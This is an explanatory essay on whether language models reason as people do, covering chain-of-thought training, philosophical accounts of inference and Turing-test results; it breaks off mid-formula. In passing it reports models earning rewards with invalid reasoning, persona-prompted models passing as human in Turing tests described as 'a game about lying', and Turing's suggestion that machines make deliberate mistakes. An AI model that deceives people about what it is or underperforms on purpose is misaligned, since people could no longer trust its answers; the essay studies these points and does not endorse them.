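# Whether the line between human reasoning and language-model reasoning is getting blurrier

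## How language models came to write out reasoning, and what is in dispute

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and produces text likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are language models with further training in conversation. For years critics described these programs as imitating reasoning without doing any. Then in 2022 researchers found that models answer better if they write out intermediate steps first. In 2024 companies began to release "reasoning models" that do this by default, and in May 2026 one such model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. The researchers quoted in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, agree that the models get important things right, but disagree about whether they do so by reasoning and whether they reason as people do.

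### Predicting the next token

A language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple units joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A unit adds up its weighted inputs, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. Developers train the network instead of writing rules for it to follow. They start with weights that do nothing useful and adjust them over a very large number of examples, each time in the direction that reduces a measure of error called the loss.

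What the network has to get right is the next token, a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the philosophical debates, write the task as computing

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁),

the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it. After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, so training punishes confident mistakes heavily.

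To produce text, the program picks a token from these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. An answer of two hundred tokens takes two hundred runs. Only the text changes from one run to the next, not the weights. Within a run, a mechanism called attention lets the network combine information from different places in the text, for example to connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy."

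Developers train language models in two stages. Pretraining uses trillions of words from websites, books and computer code, and produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Posttraining adapts the base model for use, first with examples of good responses and then with people's rankings of its outputs. Developers usually train a second network to predict these rankings and use it to score the model's outputs. Training on rankings is a form of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs judged good.

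### Prompting for steps

In 2022 a large language model could still fail at sums that a child can do. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. They put a solved problem about tennis balls before the question and changed only whether that example included its working. When the example gave just the answer, the model answered 27. When the example included the working as well, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

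Writing out steps can help because each run of the network does a limited amount of computation. A model that answers at once has to get from the question to "9" in one run. If it writes steps, it can use its own "3" as input and has only an easy addition left. Millière and Buckner cite theoretical results showing that written steps let models solve a larger class of problems, including ones whose parts must be done in order and that no single run can handle.

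Wei and colleagues found that putting eight worked examples in the prompt more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Scores on single-step problems improved little or not at all. Models well below about 100 billion weights did not benefit, and wrote fluent steps that made no sense. To test whether the model only needed more computation before answering, the researchers had it write a row of dots in place of the steps. To test whether the steps only helped it recall relevant knowledge, they had it write them after the answer. Both variants did about as well as no steps at all. The researchers also read fifty chains of thought, their name for the written steps, that had ended in a correct answer, and found the logic sound in all but two. They left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'".

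### Training for steps

Prompting drew on an ability the models already had, whereas OpenAI trained o1, released in September 2024, to improve the reasoning steps themselves. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and reports results on the AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. The accuracy of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computation while answering. OpenAI kept the raw chains of thought from users and instead showed them a summary written by the model.

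Soon afterwards, *Tulu 3* (2024) described an open method for such training and named it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the procedure for learning from human rankings but replaces the network that predicts the rankings with a function that checks the answer. For a mathematics problem, the function can compare the model's final number with the known one, and for a programming problem, it can run the code. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and training makes the kinds of text that received a 1 more probable.

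In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model without the usual stage of worked examples. They rewarded correct final answers and a fixed format that put the steps before the answer, and placed no other constraint on what the steps contained. During training, the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME. Its responses grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and came to include checks of earlier work and second attempts using a different method. At one point, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

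This is striking evidence that rewarding right answers is enough to produce behaviour that looks like deliberation, but weaker evidence that the behaviour is human. R1-Zero's steps were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of examples written in a conversational, human-like style. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that DeepSeek then added a reward for keeping to one language. The first version trained on the new examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME, a drop that Guo and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples. Further training brought the finished model to 79.8%. So R1's steps resemble a person's notes partly because its developers wanted readable text. And since the reward depends on the answer, the model can earn it even when its chain of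 thought is invalid or didn't produce the answer.

### Parrots and wishful names

The best-known statement of the sceptical view predates all of this. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a system that strings together linguistic forms from its training data according to how probably they combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contain only the forms. In their view, readers supply the meaning they find in the output, because they are used to working out what a speaker intends and do it even where there is no speaker. They also note that models such as BERT (Google, 2018) had done very well on tests of language understanding, but that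 careful changes to the test data could show that the models were relying on accidental cues.

Millière and Buckner accept that such failures matter but warn against a quick argument that often accompanies the comparison of models to parrots. The argument, which they call the redescription fallacy, is that developers train language models to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the models do, so they cannot reason. This ignores posttraining, which optimises models for other ends. It also mistakes the target of training for a full account of what the trained system does. A network might predict the next line of a proof by recalling similar proofs or by working out what follows, and the task does not determine which. These objections undercut the argument but do not show that models reason.

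The computer scientist Drew McDermott named the opposite error in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He complained of "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that assume what the programmer ought to show. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has begged the question. He advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it carried out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extended the complaint to the names of tests. When programs outscored people on a "Reading Comprehension Dataset", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, but the programs still fell well short of what people mean by reading. Quanta Magazine's essay applies the phrase "wishful mnemonics" to "reasoning models", "chains of thought" and "thinking tokens".

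One can apply McDermott's exercise of replacing suggestive names with neutral ones to OpenAI's claim that o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". In neutral terms, the claim is that after training, the text before the answer more often contains passages that withdraw an earlier line, and the answers are more often right. Both could be true even if the withdrawals didn't cause the improvement. But the exercise only shifts the burden of proof, since a procedure renamed G0034 might still turn out to implement understanding.

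People close to the work still disagree about whether language models reason. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would". Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University says models do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He compares the written steps to mumbling to jog one's memory.

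### What a score is evidence of

Bubeck and Kambhampati can agree on every test result and still disagree about competence, the general ability a test is meant to measure. A test result shows only performance, which is what a system scores. Performance can differ from competence in either direction, since a pupil who cannot add can get full marks in arithmetic by memorising the answer key, and a pupil who can add may fail a paper with print too faint to read. Millière and Buckner therefore treat performance as evidence of competence that further facts can overturn, such as the fact that the test questions were in the training data.

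A system can also use a shortcut, a pattern that yields right answers without the ability in question. A program that matches each verb to the nearest noun will get most English sentences right, but it will make errors such as "the keys to the cabinet is". Mitchell points out that a system can learn shortcuts from the regularities of a test without anyone intending it, so a high score may reflect those regularities more than the system's ability.

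Sceptics also rely on a distinction from statistics between interpolation, which is handling cases close to the training examples, and extrapolation, which is handling cases far from them. They hold that language models mostly interpolate, and that small changes to a familiar problem can expose this. Wei and colleagues ran a small experiment on extrapolation, with examples in the prompt standing in for training examples. They showed models how to join the last letters of two-word names, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn", and then tested them on names of up to four words. Models that answered directly failed on the longer names. When models wrote out steps, the larger ones did better on the longer names, but accuracy stayed below that on two-word names. It is hard to say, however, what counts as far from the training examples. A four-word name is longer than the examples but poses a familiar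 kind of task, and after a model has trained on trillions of words, it is hard to be sure that a problem resembles nothing in them.

### Three things "blurrier" could mean

The claim that the line between human and machine reasoning is getting blurrier may mean that people and models are harder to tell apart by their outputs. In that sense, it has become much truer. Millière and Buckner report that models now reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge converses by text and decides whether the other party is a person. They also report that leading models match or exceed human scores on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming.

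A blurrier line may also mean that the word "reasoning" has more borderline cases, where someone could know everything about a system and still not know whether to apply the word. When people were nearly the only ones solving unfamiliar word problems, they had little need to decide whether reasoning requires beliefs, an understanding of why the conclusion follows, or only the right kind of step from one state to the next. Language models may have some of these and lack others. But people can also disagree about a model that isn't a borderline case, as when two philosophers use sharp but different definitions and the model is a clear case under both.

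It may also mean that the process by which a model gets from question to answer has become more like a person's. Scores alone cannot establish that, as chess shows. In the 1990s a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by brute-force search through possible moves, which is not how grandmasters play. Results no longer separated the best people from the best machines, but their processes were as different as before. A model could also use a human process and still be easy to tell from a person. For example, it might add two numbers by carrying digits, as schoolchildren do, but take only a millisecond and never make a mistake.

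All three claims are about change over time. Where today's models share a feature with people, the gap has narrowed only if earlier models lacked that feature or had less of it.

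## What reasoning requires, from the strictest accounts to the loosest

Philosophers argued about what reasoning is long before language models existed, and their accounts imply different answers about whether a given model reasons. Several of them discuss the same example. A person wakes up, remembers that it rained last night, knows that if it rained last night then the streets are wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. Logicians call this pattern modus ponens: from "p" and "if p then q", conclude "q". A language model given the two premises will also produce the conclusion. Philosophers disagree about what else must be true of the person or the model for the step to be an inference, their usual word for a step of reasoning.

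### A view about what supports what

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, used the rain example to ask what turns a series of thoughts into an inference. One thought can cause another without the thinker inferring anything. A habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" may always go on to think "Yet there is so much suffering in the world". The first thought causes the second, but the depressive hasn't inferred it. Boghossian concluded that inferring "necessarily involves the thinker taking his premises to support his conclusion", and drawing the conclusion because of that. He calls this the Taking Condition. The thinker can be wrong about the support, so bad reasoning still qualifies. The condition excludes any process that happens in someone without an attempt to work out what follows from what.

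It also explains why some steps seem impossible as well as unjustified. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of arithmetic, but an ordinary person who doesn't know the proof can't see that it does. They can write the theorem underneath the axioms but can't infer it from them. A model whose training data includes the theorem can also write it there.

The condition can lead to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. Suppose the person in the rain example takes the premises to support the conclusion by believing that if both premises are true, the streets are wet. If that belief is another premise, the person must take all three premises to support the conclusion, which requires a fourth, and so on without end. If the belief isn't a premise, defenders of the condition must explain how it leads to the conclusion without a further inference. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against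 the Taking Condition*, add that such a belief should itself be rational. The belief that fingerprints on a weapon point to the butler seems to result from an earlier inference, which would have needed its own taking belief.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, replies that the most basic takings are intuitions, which people don't infer from anything. These are vivid impressions that a conclusion must be true if the premises are. He adds that a general state of mind can guide action without inference, as when a tennis player who intends to return balls on the left with a backhand just does so. This is a good answer to the regress, but it raises the question of why a general disposition to draw conclusions couldn't guide thought in the same way, without any taking. Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's first paper, thought it better to drop the taking condition.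 Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference.

Critics also complain that the condition asks too much of ordinary reasoners. A child playing hide-and-seek sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and thinks that the friend would not have left it there if they were hiding behind that tree, so they must be somewhere else. The child may have no concept of a premise or of support. Boghossian answers that the taking can be tacit, as when a practised phone user no longer has to think about each step, and that children understand "so" early. He does not extend this to animals. The piping plover, a bird that fakes a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, stops doing so for an animal that has proved harmless. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts this as reasoning, but Boghossian does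 not, because he doubts that the bird could have done otherwise in the relevant sense. He also excludes the unconscious processes by which the visual system builds a three-dimensional scene, since nobody holds a person responsible for them.

Machines fail Boghossian's standard for the same reason. He is interested in inference for which people can hold the reasoner responsible, and with a machine they would at best blame its designers, builders or users. This conclusion follows from his choice of subject, as he acknowledges, rather than from any finding about machines.

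In the rain example, a person has to take the premises to support the conclusion, at least tacitly. The evidence is that they would say "so", and would back down if shown that the conclusion didn't follow. A model would need to make judgements, draw its conclusion because it takes the premises to support it, and control that step enough to answer for it. Its writing "therefore" is weak evidence, because the word is all over its training data. Boghossian quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit, who gives a more specific reason for excluding robots: they can't ask themselves whether one proposition is consistent with another and then attend to the answer. Reasoning models now write out such questions in their chains of thought. If the questions affect what comes next, the gap Pettit described has narrowed, though he also required that the thinker ask out of a desire to settle what to believe.

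### Commitments to other people

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom argued that reasoning depends on what people can demand of one another. In his view, a speaker who asserts something is committed to what follows from it and has to give reasons for it if someone asks. Speakers keep track of what each has committed to and what each is entitled to say. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things, but it doesn't treat "red" as implying "coloured" or as ruling out "green", so it has made no claim.

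On Brandom's account, someone who says that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, is committed to the streets being wet, even if they haven't thought about it. Reasoning means acknowledging that commitment, and giving up one of the original claims if the streets turn out to be dry. Over a whole conversation, a model would have to accept what follows from its earlier statements, defend a conclusion against a bad objection and withdraw a premise after a good one. Researchers can test for this, and a model that agreed with whichever objection came last would fail. Better models could therefore come closer to satisfying the account. But undertaking a commitment also means being liable for it later, and it seems odd to hold a model to what it said yesterday if it keeps no record of the conversation.

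### Rules that ignore the subject matter

*Inferential Transitions* (Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, 2018) sets responsibility aside and describes inference as a kind of mental step, the "bare inferential transition", which must meet three conditions. First, the starting thought and the resulting one must both consist of parts in a definite arrangement, as sentences do. (A picture of a banana can be cut anywhere and each piece still shows something, but "Bananas are often yellow" divides sensibly only at certain places.) Second, the mind must have a built-in rule that applies because of that arrangement, such as one that produces G(x) from F(x) and "if F(x) then G(x)". Third, nothing else may intervene to cause the step. The thinker doesn't have to believe the rule or even know about it, so Carroll's regress never begins.

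This makes the second premise of the rain example essential. A mind that went straight from "it rained" to "the streets are wet" would not be inferring, even if it followed a fixed internal rule, because that rule would be about rain. The person must have the thought "if it rained, the streets are wet", and a mechanism that would handle any other "if" thought in the same way.

Such a step can be unconscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a statement of the form "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed p for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. People then processed q more easily, but flashing q did not help them process p. If p and q were merely associated, the effect should ideally have worked in both directions.

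It is harder to find out whether a model makes such transitions than whether it gets the right answer. Whether a mind has a rule built in depends on what it would do if nothing interfered. So a mind can have the rule but seldom act on it, for example because of limited memory, or act in line with the rule without having it. Researchers would need to know whether the model's internal states have sentence-like parts, and whether one mechanism handles every subject. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) cites a study suggesting that networks of this kind don't bind variables, which means attaching a particular value to a placeholder such as x. However, experimenters have since trained a network that tracks variables whatever their names.

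The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a less demanding line, which Millière and Buckner apply to language models. A content-specific computation is valid only because of what its inputs are about, as when a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". A non-content-specific computation follows the same procedure whatever its inputs are about. Examples include modus ponens and many procedures unrelated to logic or sentences, such as sorting a list.

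A person who has often seen wet streets after rain can reach the conclusion by either kind of computation, and so can a model that has often read about them. One way to tell which they used is to replace the familiar words with made-up ones: if it blicked last night, the streets are dax, and it blicked last night. A person or model that concludes that the streets are dax can't be relying on what it has learned about blicking. It may still be relying on having seen similar exercises, so evidence from inside the model also matters. People's reasoning isn't always independent of content either, since a believable conclusion can lead them to accept an invalid argument. Shea thinks that human concepts support both kinds of computation, so content-specific steps in a model don't by themselves set it apart from people.

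### What a lioness can infer

The loosest account is by Cameron Buckner (2019), who wanted to include animals and infants that have no language. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them, but Buckner describes a population that has learned it can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who sees a giraffe in the sand judges the situation to be like the earlier ones and attacks. Buckner counts this as an inference because she uses experience to interpret an ambiguous sight flexibly, though she follows no logical rule. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that she could also infer badly. If the sand were slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe, she would make the same judgement and be kicked in the head.

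A person can satisfy this account by recognising that the morning is like other mornings after rain and putting on boots. Millière and Buckner write that a model would need general procedures that respond to structure in its internal representations, not just memorised input-output pairs. Success on cases that look different from familiar ones but resemble them in the ways that matter would be good evidence of such procedures. They find increasingly suggestive evidence that models can qualify "in principle, if not in practice" on accounts that define reasoning by the kind of step rather than by responsibility.

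### Whether a thinker must be rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, start from rationality instead, and conclude that ChatGPT does not think at all. Their argument has two premises:

- If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
- If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.

Both can be true only if ChatGPT does not think.

Here, a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. As Gottlieb and colleagues report the argument, Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that ChatGPT's beliefs, if it had any, would be about statistical patterns among tokens. In the rain example, the model would go from something like "in texts about rain, 'wet' tends to follow 'the streets are'" to "the streets are wet", but facts about which words go together are not evidence about the streets.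 On the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang accept that thinkers make mistakes. But they argue that something that never responded correctly to its evidence would be better described as not a thinker than as an extremely irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject the first premise. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's working concludes that the pupil inferred badly, not that the pupil made no inference. They argue that an irrational model likewise makes incorrect inferences, which are still inferences, and so it thinks. This is convincing when only a few steps are faulty, but less so in the extreme case that Stoljar and Zhang describe, because a teacher who found no connection between any of the pupil's lines would have little reason to call them inferences.

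Models have become much better at mathematics since 2024, but this does not refute the second premise, which never depended on how often the model was right. If its beliefs are about tokens, a longer and better proof is only a longer series of beliefs about tokens. Changes in training matter more. Millière and Buckner describe an argument that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, because it favours factually accurate outputs. Rewarding a model for writing code that works when run might do the same. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that even training to predict the next word is no reason to deny that a model represents the world.

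Stoljar and Zhang also concede that a model's conclusions might be about tokens too, in which case its inferences could be correct. They regard this as little comfort, but by their own definition such a model could be rational. The argument would then show only that the model thinks only about words. That would hardly be a restriction in formal mathematics, where a proof's validity depends only on the arrangement of its symbols.

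### A mind made of associations

Although Gottlieb and colleagues reject this argument against thinking machines, they doubt that models infer. They propose that models, if they think at all, probably do so purely by association, as when "Paris" brings France to mind.

Their test for whether a step is an association or an inference is what can change it. Psychologists weaken an association by extinction, which means repeatedly presenting one thing without the other, as when a dog keeps hearing a bell but gets no food. They can also use counterconditioning, which attaches the opposite value to something, as when a dog that likes to leave the yard gets a shock each time it tries. Argument doesn't weaken an association, so someone who got sick from poisoned fish may still feel sick at the smell of fish, despite knowing that the poison was to blame. Inferences do respond to reasons. Quilty-Dunn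 and Mandelbaum imagine someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that every yellow one was part of an elaborate prank. That person will stop inferring that something is yellow because it is a banana. Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if only extinction or counterconditioning can change a step, it is probably associative.

Gottlieb and colleagues then go through the ways of changing what a model does. They treat more pretraining as extinction. A model that has only ever seen "furiously" after "sleep" will stop writing it after training on enough of Wikipedia. Training on human rankings is counterconditioning, since low scores discourage replies such as "that's a stupid question". Turning up the setting that makes outputs more random doesn't act on any particular step, so it reveals no more about the steps than an electrode in the brain would. Chatting with a model looks most like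 giving it reasons. If a user adds that a tarpaulin covered the street all night, the model may no longer conclude that the street is wet. Gottlieb and colleagues accept that models seem to respond appropriately to such remarks, but deny that a remark can be the model's reason. They argue that to act for a reason one has to believe it, and that a model's beliefs would be in its weights, which do not change during a chat.

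This is the weakest part of their case. A person with severe amnesia, who will have forgotten about the tarpaulin in ten minutes, can still take it into account now. That requires only a passing judgement, not a lasting belief, and Gottlieb and colleagues count passing judgements as thoughts. A prompt does change the numbers that the network computes with its weights, and those numbers might amount to a passing judgement. Reasoning models make the problem harder to avoid, because if a model's own written check leads it to a different answer, neither extinction nor counterconditioning caused the change. A model may repeat its mistake in the next conversation, but so may the person with amnesia after forgetting, so the repetition doesn't show that no judgement was made.

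Rewards for checkable answers fit the scheme easily, as another kind of counterconditioning. But a teacher who marks answers right or wrong is also rewarding and discouraging, and a pupil can learn long division that way. If all training counts as conditioning and no prompt counts as a reason, the test will classify every language model as associative, even one that could apply modus ponens to any subject. No improvement in models could then count against that conclusion, which weakens the test as evidence. And if Buckner is right that inference is a refined form of association, a purely associative mind might still be able to reason.

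### Where better performance counts

Suppose an older model solves the rain problem but fails when someone rewords it or replaces rain with a nonsense word. A newer model handles every version. For Buckner, the newer model's success is direct evidence of reasoning, since he mostly asks that a system handle new cases flexibly, and a model can meet his standard to a greater or lesser degree. The success is also good evidence of non-content-specific computation, if the training data contained nothing too similar. Brandom could count it as evidence of reasoning if the newer model also stood by its conclusions or retracted them when it should. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it is a reason to look for a built-in rule, but confirming the rule would take evidence from inside the model. The older model's failures don't prove that it lacked such a rule.

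For Boghossian, higher scores make no difference as long as people don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. Higher scores also don't answer the arguments of Stoljar and Zhang or Gottlieb and colleagues, which depend on what a model's states are about and how one can change them. If any of these arguments is right, rising scores have not narrowed the gap between human and model reasoning.

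Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) take a similar position about language in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment depends on what the speaker intends. They argue that all words, not just ambiguous ones, depend on such intentions for their meaning, and that a model has none, so nothing determines what its words mean. They accept that people can still learn from the output. But if they are right, a model that writes "The streets are wet" has not said anything about the streets, and answering every question correctly would not change that.

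## Whether imitating reasoning well enough is reasoning

Unlike Hattangadi and Schoubye, who set a machine's answers aside, the British mathematician Alan Turing preferred to judge by them. He opened *Computing machinery and intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He doubted that defining the words would settle it, and he replaced the question with a game.

### Turing's game

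In Turing's original game, a judge exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman. The man pretends to be the woman, and the judge must work out which is which. Turing asked how judges would do if a machine took the man's place. Researchers now usually set a machine against a person and ask the judge to find the person. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) presents Turing's reasoning as a challenge: if a machine can imitate people on every topic, on what grounds could anyone call the person intelligent but not the machine? Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that Turing did not claim that winning logically guarantees thought.

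He also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, treat this figure as the pass mark, but according to *Who are you?* (2026) it was only a forecast.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of UC San Diego ran the best-known Turing tests of language models. In an early version, each judge talked to one partner and said whether it was a person. Judges took GPT-4, with its best prompt, for a person in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people.

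In 2025 Jones and Bergen used a harder version of the Turing test, in which the judge talks to a person and a model at the same time and must decide which is the human. They told some models to adopt a persona so that the replies would read like an ordinary person's instead of a polished assistant's. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that, with a persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced judges that it was the human in 73% of games, and Meta's Llama 3.1 did so in 56%. Without one, the rates dropped sharply. The study appeared in PNAS in May 2026. According to Popular AI's *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (2026), GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

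Judges who saw no difference would have picked the model as the human half the time, so a rate of 73% means that they often noticed a difference and drew the wrong conclusion from it. The importance of the persona also suggests that they responded more to manner than to reasoning. Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" in Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*. A machine can even lose by reasoning too well. Turing expected this and suggested that a machine would have to make arithmetic mistakes on purpose.

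Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran 72,191 tests of 37 AI systems with 1,916 human judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. The tasks included conversation, captioning pictures, associating words and estimating colours. The results are better evidence that people and models are getting harder to tell apart.

### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would win Turing's game without thinking. A large and clever team lists in advance a good reply to anything a judge could say at any point in a conversation. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the listed reply. Philosophers call it Blockhead. It behaves like an intelligent person, but almost nobody thinks it is intelligent, because it only retrieves what its makers wrote. So behaviour alone can't make something intelligent,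 and it matters how the machine produces its answers.

Nobody could build Blockhead. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³⁰ strings of a hundred words. Even if only one in 10³⁰⁰ made sense, Blockhead's list would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A language model can't work that way either. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro says a version of Llama 3.1 takes up about 140 gigabytes and puts its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes. The model is 30 to 100 times smaller, so it can't have stored all the text word for word, let alone a reply to every possible remark. This doesn't show that the model understands anything, since ordinary file compression also exploits patterns. The size difference doesn't rule out that the model memorised the answers to a particular test, either. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural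 networks learned millions of randomly assigned labels, which followed no rule. They suggest treating Blockhead as the default explanation until evidence rules it out.

Block's conclusion therefore applies to language models even though his description of the machine doesn't: their answers alone don't settle whether they reason.

### A room that follows rules

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, even if the program doesn't rely on a list of stored replies. He imagined sitting in a room with a rulebook, written in English, for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes out characters that they read as good answers, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer program also manipulates symbols by their shape alone.

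The Chinese room thought experiment applies to language models more directly than Blockhead does. With enough time and paper, a person who knew no Chinese could do all of a model's arithmetic by hand and produce its answer to a Chinese question.

The systems reply, the usual response, is that the person is only part of the room and the whole room understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and there would still be no understanding of Chinese. Gilestro points out that no single neuron understands anything either, so if the parts' lack of understanding carried over to the whole, brains wouldn't understand language. That is a good objection to arguing from the part to the whole, but it gives no reason to think the room does understand, so Gilestro goes too far in calling Searle's argument "largely defused".

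Searle's argument is about understanding. Suppose the rulebook includes a general procedure for modus ponens. An account that defines inference by the form of the step implies that the room can infer even if nothing in it understands Chinese. Boghossian's account implies that it can't, unless something in the room takes the premises to support the conclusion. So the Chinese Room counts against machine reasoning only if one already assumes that reasoning requires understanding.

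The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller proposed a similar case with a more testable result. In Freire and colleagues' summary, a hyper-intelligent octopus listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them and eventually impersonates one of them. It can chat plausibly, but it fails when a good reply requires connecting words to things it has never observed. Unlike Searle's room, the octopus fails in a way others can detect, so a critic who relies on it should expect models to fail at such tasks, and should count it against the argument if they stop failing. The argument also assumes that meaning is a relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate. If meaning instead depends on how words relate to one another, text might be enough to learn it.

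### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also remarked that a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn anything down. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and a program that imitates a chess player well enough is playing chess. Whether simulated reasoning is reasoning depends on whether reasoning is more like fire or more like addition and chess.

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) in effect treat reasoning like arithmetic, where imitating it well enough is doing it. They define reasoning as solving problems or arriving at new information through one's "own intellectual capacity", and argue that this can be purely a matter of behaviour. A reasoning model imitates the steps people take when they think aloud. It can use what it has written to find a mistake and try another approach, whereas a parrot gains no information from its own squawks. Kempt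 and Lavie accept that *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* described earlier models well, but think the comparison with parrots no longer fits.

They call the models' process "fundamentally different" from human reasoning because it lacks common sense and any grounding in the world, and say that one wrong step can spoil everything after it. They would rather ask whether a model's reasoning is "human-level" than "human-like". If they are right, models can become as good as people at reasoning without reasoning more like them.

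In support, Kempt and Lavie observe that children learn to reason partly by copying others, and that adults often use methods they couldn't justify. This shows that imitation can lead to reasoning, but not that it is reasoning. A pupil may start long division by copying the teacher's layout, but whether the pupil has learned to divide depends on whether they can do it with new numbers. To exclude Blockhead from their definition, Kempt and Lavie would also have to explain what makes a capacity a system's "own" and "intellectual", which is much of what the dispute is about.

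Gilestro puts the burden on the critics instead. To call a performance mimicry is to claim that it lacks something the real thing has, and he asks what observation would reveal that missing property. Let I be the claim that a system is intelligent, B the evidence from its behaviour and M the evidence about its mechanism. Then

P(I | B, M) ∝ P(B, M | I) × P(I),

so the probability of I after seeing the evidence depends on how well I predicts that evidence and on how probable I was to begin with. Now suppose a critic says that real intelligence also needs an essence, E, that makes no difference to B or M. No evidence can then change the probability of E, so the critic's conclusion is the one they started with. Gilestro would drop E by Ockham's razor, the principle that one shouldn't posit more than the evidence requires.

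Gilestro finds the same pattern in the treatment of Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman. In 1772 eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her because printers didn't believe an African could have written her poems. They certified that she had, but Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley; but it could not produce a poet". Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the argument.

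This argument works against critics who can't say what is missing. But the built-in rules that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe would make a difference to the mechanism, and the responsibility that Boghossian describes is visible in how people treat one another. A critic may also be making a claim about what the word "reasoning" requires, which isn't a prediction. Gilestro defines intelligence as the flexible pursuit of goals in many environments, which already assumes that performance counts. He accepts that questions about grounding and norms remain open.

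### The model as a Markov kernel

Many critics base their arguments on what a language model is. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025), for example, describes it mathematically as a Markov kernel. In a Markov process, what happens next depends only on the current state. A language model can read at most L tokens, so we can treat the last L tokens as its state, x. The Markov kernel is the function that gives, for each x, a probability distribution over the next token, written κ(· | x).

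Højer then defines what logical behaviour would look like. Let t be a change to the prompt that preserves its logic, such as putting "if it rained, the streets are wet" before "it rained" instead of after it. The model's predictions should hardly change:

V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε,

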